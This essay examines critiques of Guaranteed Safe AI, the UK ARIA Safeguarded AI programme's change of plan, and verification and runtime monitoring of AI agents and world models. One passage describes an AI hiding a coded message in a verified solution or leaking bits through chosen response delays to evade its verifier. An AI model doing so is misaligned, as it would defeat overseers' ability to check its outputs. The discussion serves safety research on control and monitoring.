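Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, collected and answered objections to the proposal in the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She quotes Andrew Dickson, who wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that any proof would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where the guarantee covered the logic of the onboard software but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that proving safety in an open world "relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible", meaning that the model would have to represent exactly how much its designers don't know.

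Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 49, and this may be all that the safety proof needs. Dickson doubts that anyone can guarantee the safety of machines that synthesise DNA, because he thinks predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann proposes a more limited check. A model would test each pairing of a protein in the virus with a protein on the surface of human cells to determine whether it could let the virus into a cell. If no pair could, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells.

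This answers the demand for exact predictions well, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich. A cautious limit is safe only if the true value lies within it, and designers must also know which effects to limit. Ammann's check covers infection, so a DNA sequence for a toxin that damages cells from outside could pass it.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests in a comment below the post that the synthesiser should make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine then needs no model of the human body. The board still has to judge each sequence, and researchers can't make a new one until the board has approved it.

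Dickson also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann considers short guarantees useful and points to Black-Box Simplex, in which the AI's next few actions only have to leave the system in a state from which the backup can recover. This works only if recovery is possible and the harm shows up in time. Suppose an AI designs a drug that 10,000 new patients start taking each month, and a serious side effect appears after five years. About 600,000 people will have taken the drug before any measurement contradicts the model, and a backup controller cannot reverse their exposure.

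An AI might also hide something harmful, such as a coded message, in a solution that passes the verifier. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter points out that the AI could also send information through its response time. If it could choose among eight distinguishable delays, it could add three bits to every answer.

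Ammann limits the proposal to well-understood fields that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. She considers power grids and supply chains suitable but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. The critiques she answers include Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In a comment that the replies attribute to him, he expresses frustration that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of AI in general to argue that it is important.

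The complaint is fair, since a proof that an AI manages a power grid safely doesn't cover how it might influence the people it talks to. Ammann argues that verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that other AI systems, or people using them, could do. She doesn't claim that the approach would solve every problem. Limiting that damage would be valuable, but it is less than a guarantee for general AI.

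Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but says it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is true of an unconditional guarantee, but Dalrymple and colleagues define theirs relative to a world model, and a monitor is useful because that model may be wrong. Still, Hatfield-Dodds's remark shows why the word "guaranteed" can mislead. If safety depends partly on the monitor, any claim about the whole system must include the chance that the monitor misses something. Hatfield-Dodds also says he would find a working demonstration more convincing than further papers.

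### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to produce such demonstrations through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. The programme's original aim, described in a thesis from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's outputs before they take effect.

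Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for a change of plan. AI has advanced faster than the organisers expected, so they moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

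ARIA cancelled a planned second call for projects on AI in physical systems, though the projects from the first phase will run to completion. It is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA said rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can also use an equally capable AI without one.

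Runtime monitoring remains in the thesis as an additional layer of defence that compares observations with the model. Ammann also still describes possible physical systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, whose combined behaviour would have a certificate. But for now the programme has moved to software, where it is easier to specify exactly what the system should do. It attributes the change to the pace and politics of AI, so the change isn't evidence that broad world models are impossible. It does, however, postpone the large physical demonstrations that could have been used to answer the critics.

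### Agents that act through software

Many AI agents now act by calling software tools, for example to cancel a booking or issue a refund. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a plan verified in advance with checks during operation. A language model first turns an organisation's written policies into formal rules and writes a contract for each tool, stating what the tool requires and returns. People then check the rules and contracts by hand.

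Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. The airline allows this only within 24 hours of booking and only if the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent writes a plan as a set of steps and conditions, and an automated verifier checks that every tool call meets that tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path follows the rules. A plan that checks the booking time but not whether the customer has already flown fails verification before the agent calls any tool.

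The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call during operation. The parts correspond closely to those of the braking car.

| Part | Braking car | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations for speed and distance | Contracts that describe the tools |
| Command check | Does the command leave enough room to stop? | Does the call follow the rules and the tool's requirements? |
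| Model monitor | Did the speed fall as predicted? | Did the tool return what its contract promises? |
| Response to a bad command | Full braking | Block the call and look for another path in the plan |
| Response to a wrong model | Full braking | Abort the task |

Soteria, the system by He and colleagues, aborts the task when a tool breaks its contract, because the plan was verified on the assumption that the contract would hold. In tests on 207 tasks with four language models, Soteria never violated the formal rules, while the best alternative followed them in at most 93% of cases. It also completed about 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives, because the agent could use the plan to find other options after a blocked call.

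The gain in completed tasks is stronger evidence than the perfect score that the design is useful. The monitor blocks any call that would violate a formal rule, and the tests measured compliance with those same rules, which makes a perfect score less surprising. If the people who checked the rules had missed one, the monitor would not have enforced it and the score would still have been perfect.

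The monitor also relies on what the tools report. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* why this can be a problem in engineering. In their example, an agent redesigning a battery cooling plate has to widen its channels from 1.5 to 1.6 mm. The design program may report that it saved the file even though the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. A simulation of the old design may then run without errors and produce a convincing report about the wrong part.

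Their framework therefore compares the design before and after each change instead of relying on the program's success message. It rejects a result if a rule has clearly failed, and holds it if a required fact is unknown. Two reports based on the same faulty simulation grid don't count as independent evidence. Before a new design becomes official, the framework also checks whether another task has changed the official version in the meantime.

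Wang and colleagues report no hazardous changes to the official design in 29 test cases and stress that this result doesn't measure the probability of safety. Even if the cases had been a random sample of real tasks, the true rate of hazardous changes could be almost 10%. Some of their other tests showed that the prototypes had left out mandatory checks.

Software agents often lack a fallback as simple as braking. Holding a new design causes a delay but leaves the old one in use, whereas aborting a task halfway can be worse than finishing it. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and aborts before booking the replacement, the customer has no flight. Soteria's check that a plan can't get stuck helps only while the tools behave as their contracts specify, and a contract violation is what triggers an abort. Designers can reduce the risk by ordering the steps carefully, for example by reserving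 the new flight before cancelling the old one. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person, have no fallback once complete.

### Monitoring, adaptation and renewed assurance

If a monitor shows that a learned world model no longer fits reality, developers may retrain it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, separates three tasks that are easy to confuse. Monitoring detects the mismatch, adaptation changes the model or the controller, and assurance renewal determines whether the earlier safety claims still apply to the changed system.

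The review warns that small prediction errors don't prove safety. In one experiment it describes, researchers altered the last layer of a learned model for balancing a pole on a cart. The controller that used the model then performed much worse, even though the model fitted its validation data as well as before. Average accuracy can stay the same while the model becomes wrong about the few actions the controller chooses.

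Better predictions after retraining don't prove safety either. Suppose retraining halves the standard deviation of a car's normal speed residual from 0.2 to 0.1 m/s, but the developers keep the old alarm threshold of 0.66 m/s. A mismatch that shifts the residual by 0.5 m/s used to trigger an alarm on about 21% of samples. It now does so on only about 5%, because there is less noise to push the residual over the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.33 m/s, which restores it to the original 3.3 standard deviations, would raise detection to about 96% of samples.

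Wang and colleagues list other safeguards that an update can invalidate.

| What changes | What developers must check again |
|---|---|
| The network that interprets sensor data | The calibration of the model's internal state |
| The model of how the world changes | Uncertainty margins and safety filters |
| The definition of cost or risk | The ranking of possible plans |
| Sensors or software | Limits on response time |

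They recommend testing each update on a fixed set of normal and difficult situations, then running it alongside the old version or in a small part of the fleet before giving it full control. Developers should keep the old version so that they can restore it. If the retraining data don't show when the fallback was in control, the model may learn to treat a rescue as normal driving. An attacker who can alter these data may also be able to change the model's behaviour. The review found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically renew the safety case of a continuously updated world model.

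Dividing the system into parts with explicit contracts may reduce the work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes placing a Simplex layer around a controller built from large learned models. Neural networks turn sensor data into a symbolic world model, such as a list of objects with their positions and the uncertainty of each. The monitor checks this model against stated conditions.

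If developers replace the network that recognises pedestrians and the new one meets the same contract, they may not have to verify the whole car again. But many of the earlier proofs may no longer hold if they change what the symbolic model represents. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test how much verification work the contract would save. It also acknowledges that if the symbolic model omits a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be logically correct and still not match the real road. The contract helps only if someone can check that the network meets it on real roads.

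### Does an explicit model make safety easier to establish?

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the complaint that world models are inaccurate by pointing out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world. An explicit model lets other people examine those beliefs. A regulator can ask why a car's model assumes it can brake at 8 m/s², and a monitor can test that figure on the road. If the same assumption exists only in a neural network's weights, neither can check it directly.

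Critics can reply that an explicit model only moves the burden from checking the AI to validating the model. Supporters partly agree. Ammann writes in the revised thesis that as proofs become easier, trust depends more on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. Dickson had similarly argued that AI would help with proofs but that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification.

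Relying on a world model is worthwhile if the model is easier to validate than the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But the rules of chess are complete because people invented them, while nobody has a complete list of the rules that govern an economy or a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable. They also accept that only experience in each field can show whether the world model or the AI's own decision rules are easier to interpret.

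Dalrymple and colleagues offer another reason for optimism, arguing that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This shows at most that the AI could have such a model. People would still need a version they could understand and check, and the AI may be able to predict events that people can't.

The case for explicit models is therefore much stronger for a tool with a written contract, or a machine with measurable physics, than for an AI that advises millions of people. For such tools and machines, developers may also be able to reuse a validated model across many AI systems, which saves work but also spreads any errors in the model. If fifty grid operators verify their controllers against one model that omits a type of fault, all fifty proofs can fail for the same reason, and monitors built from that model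 may miss the fault in every grid.
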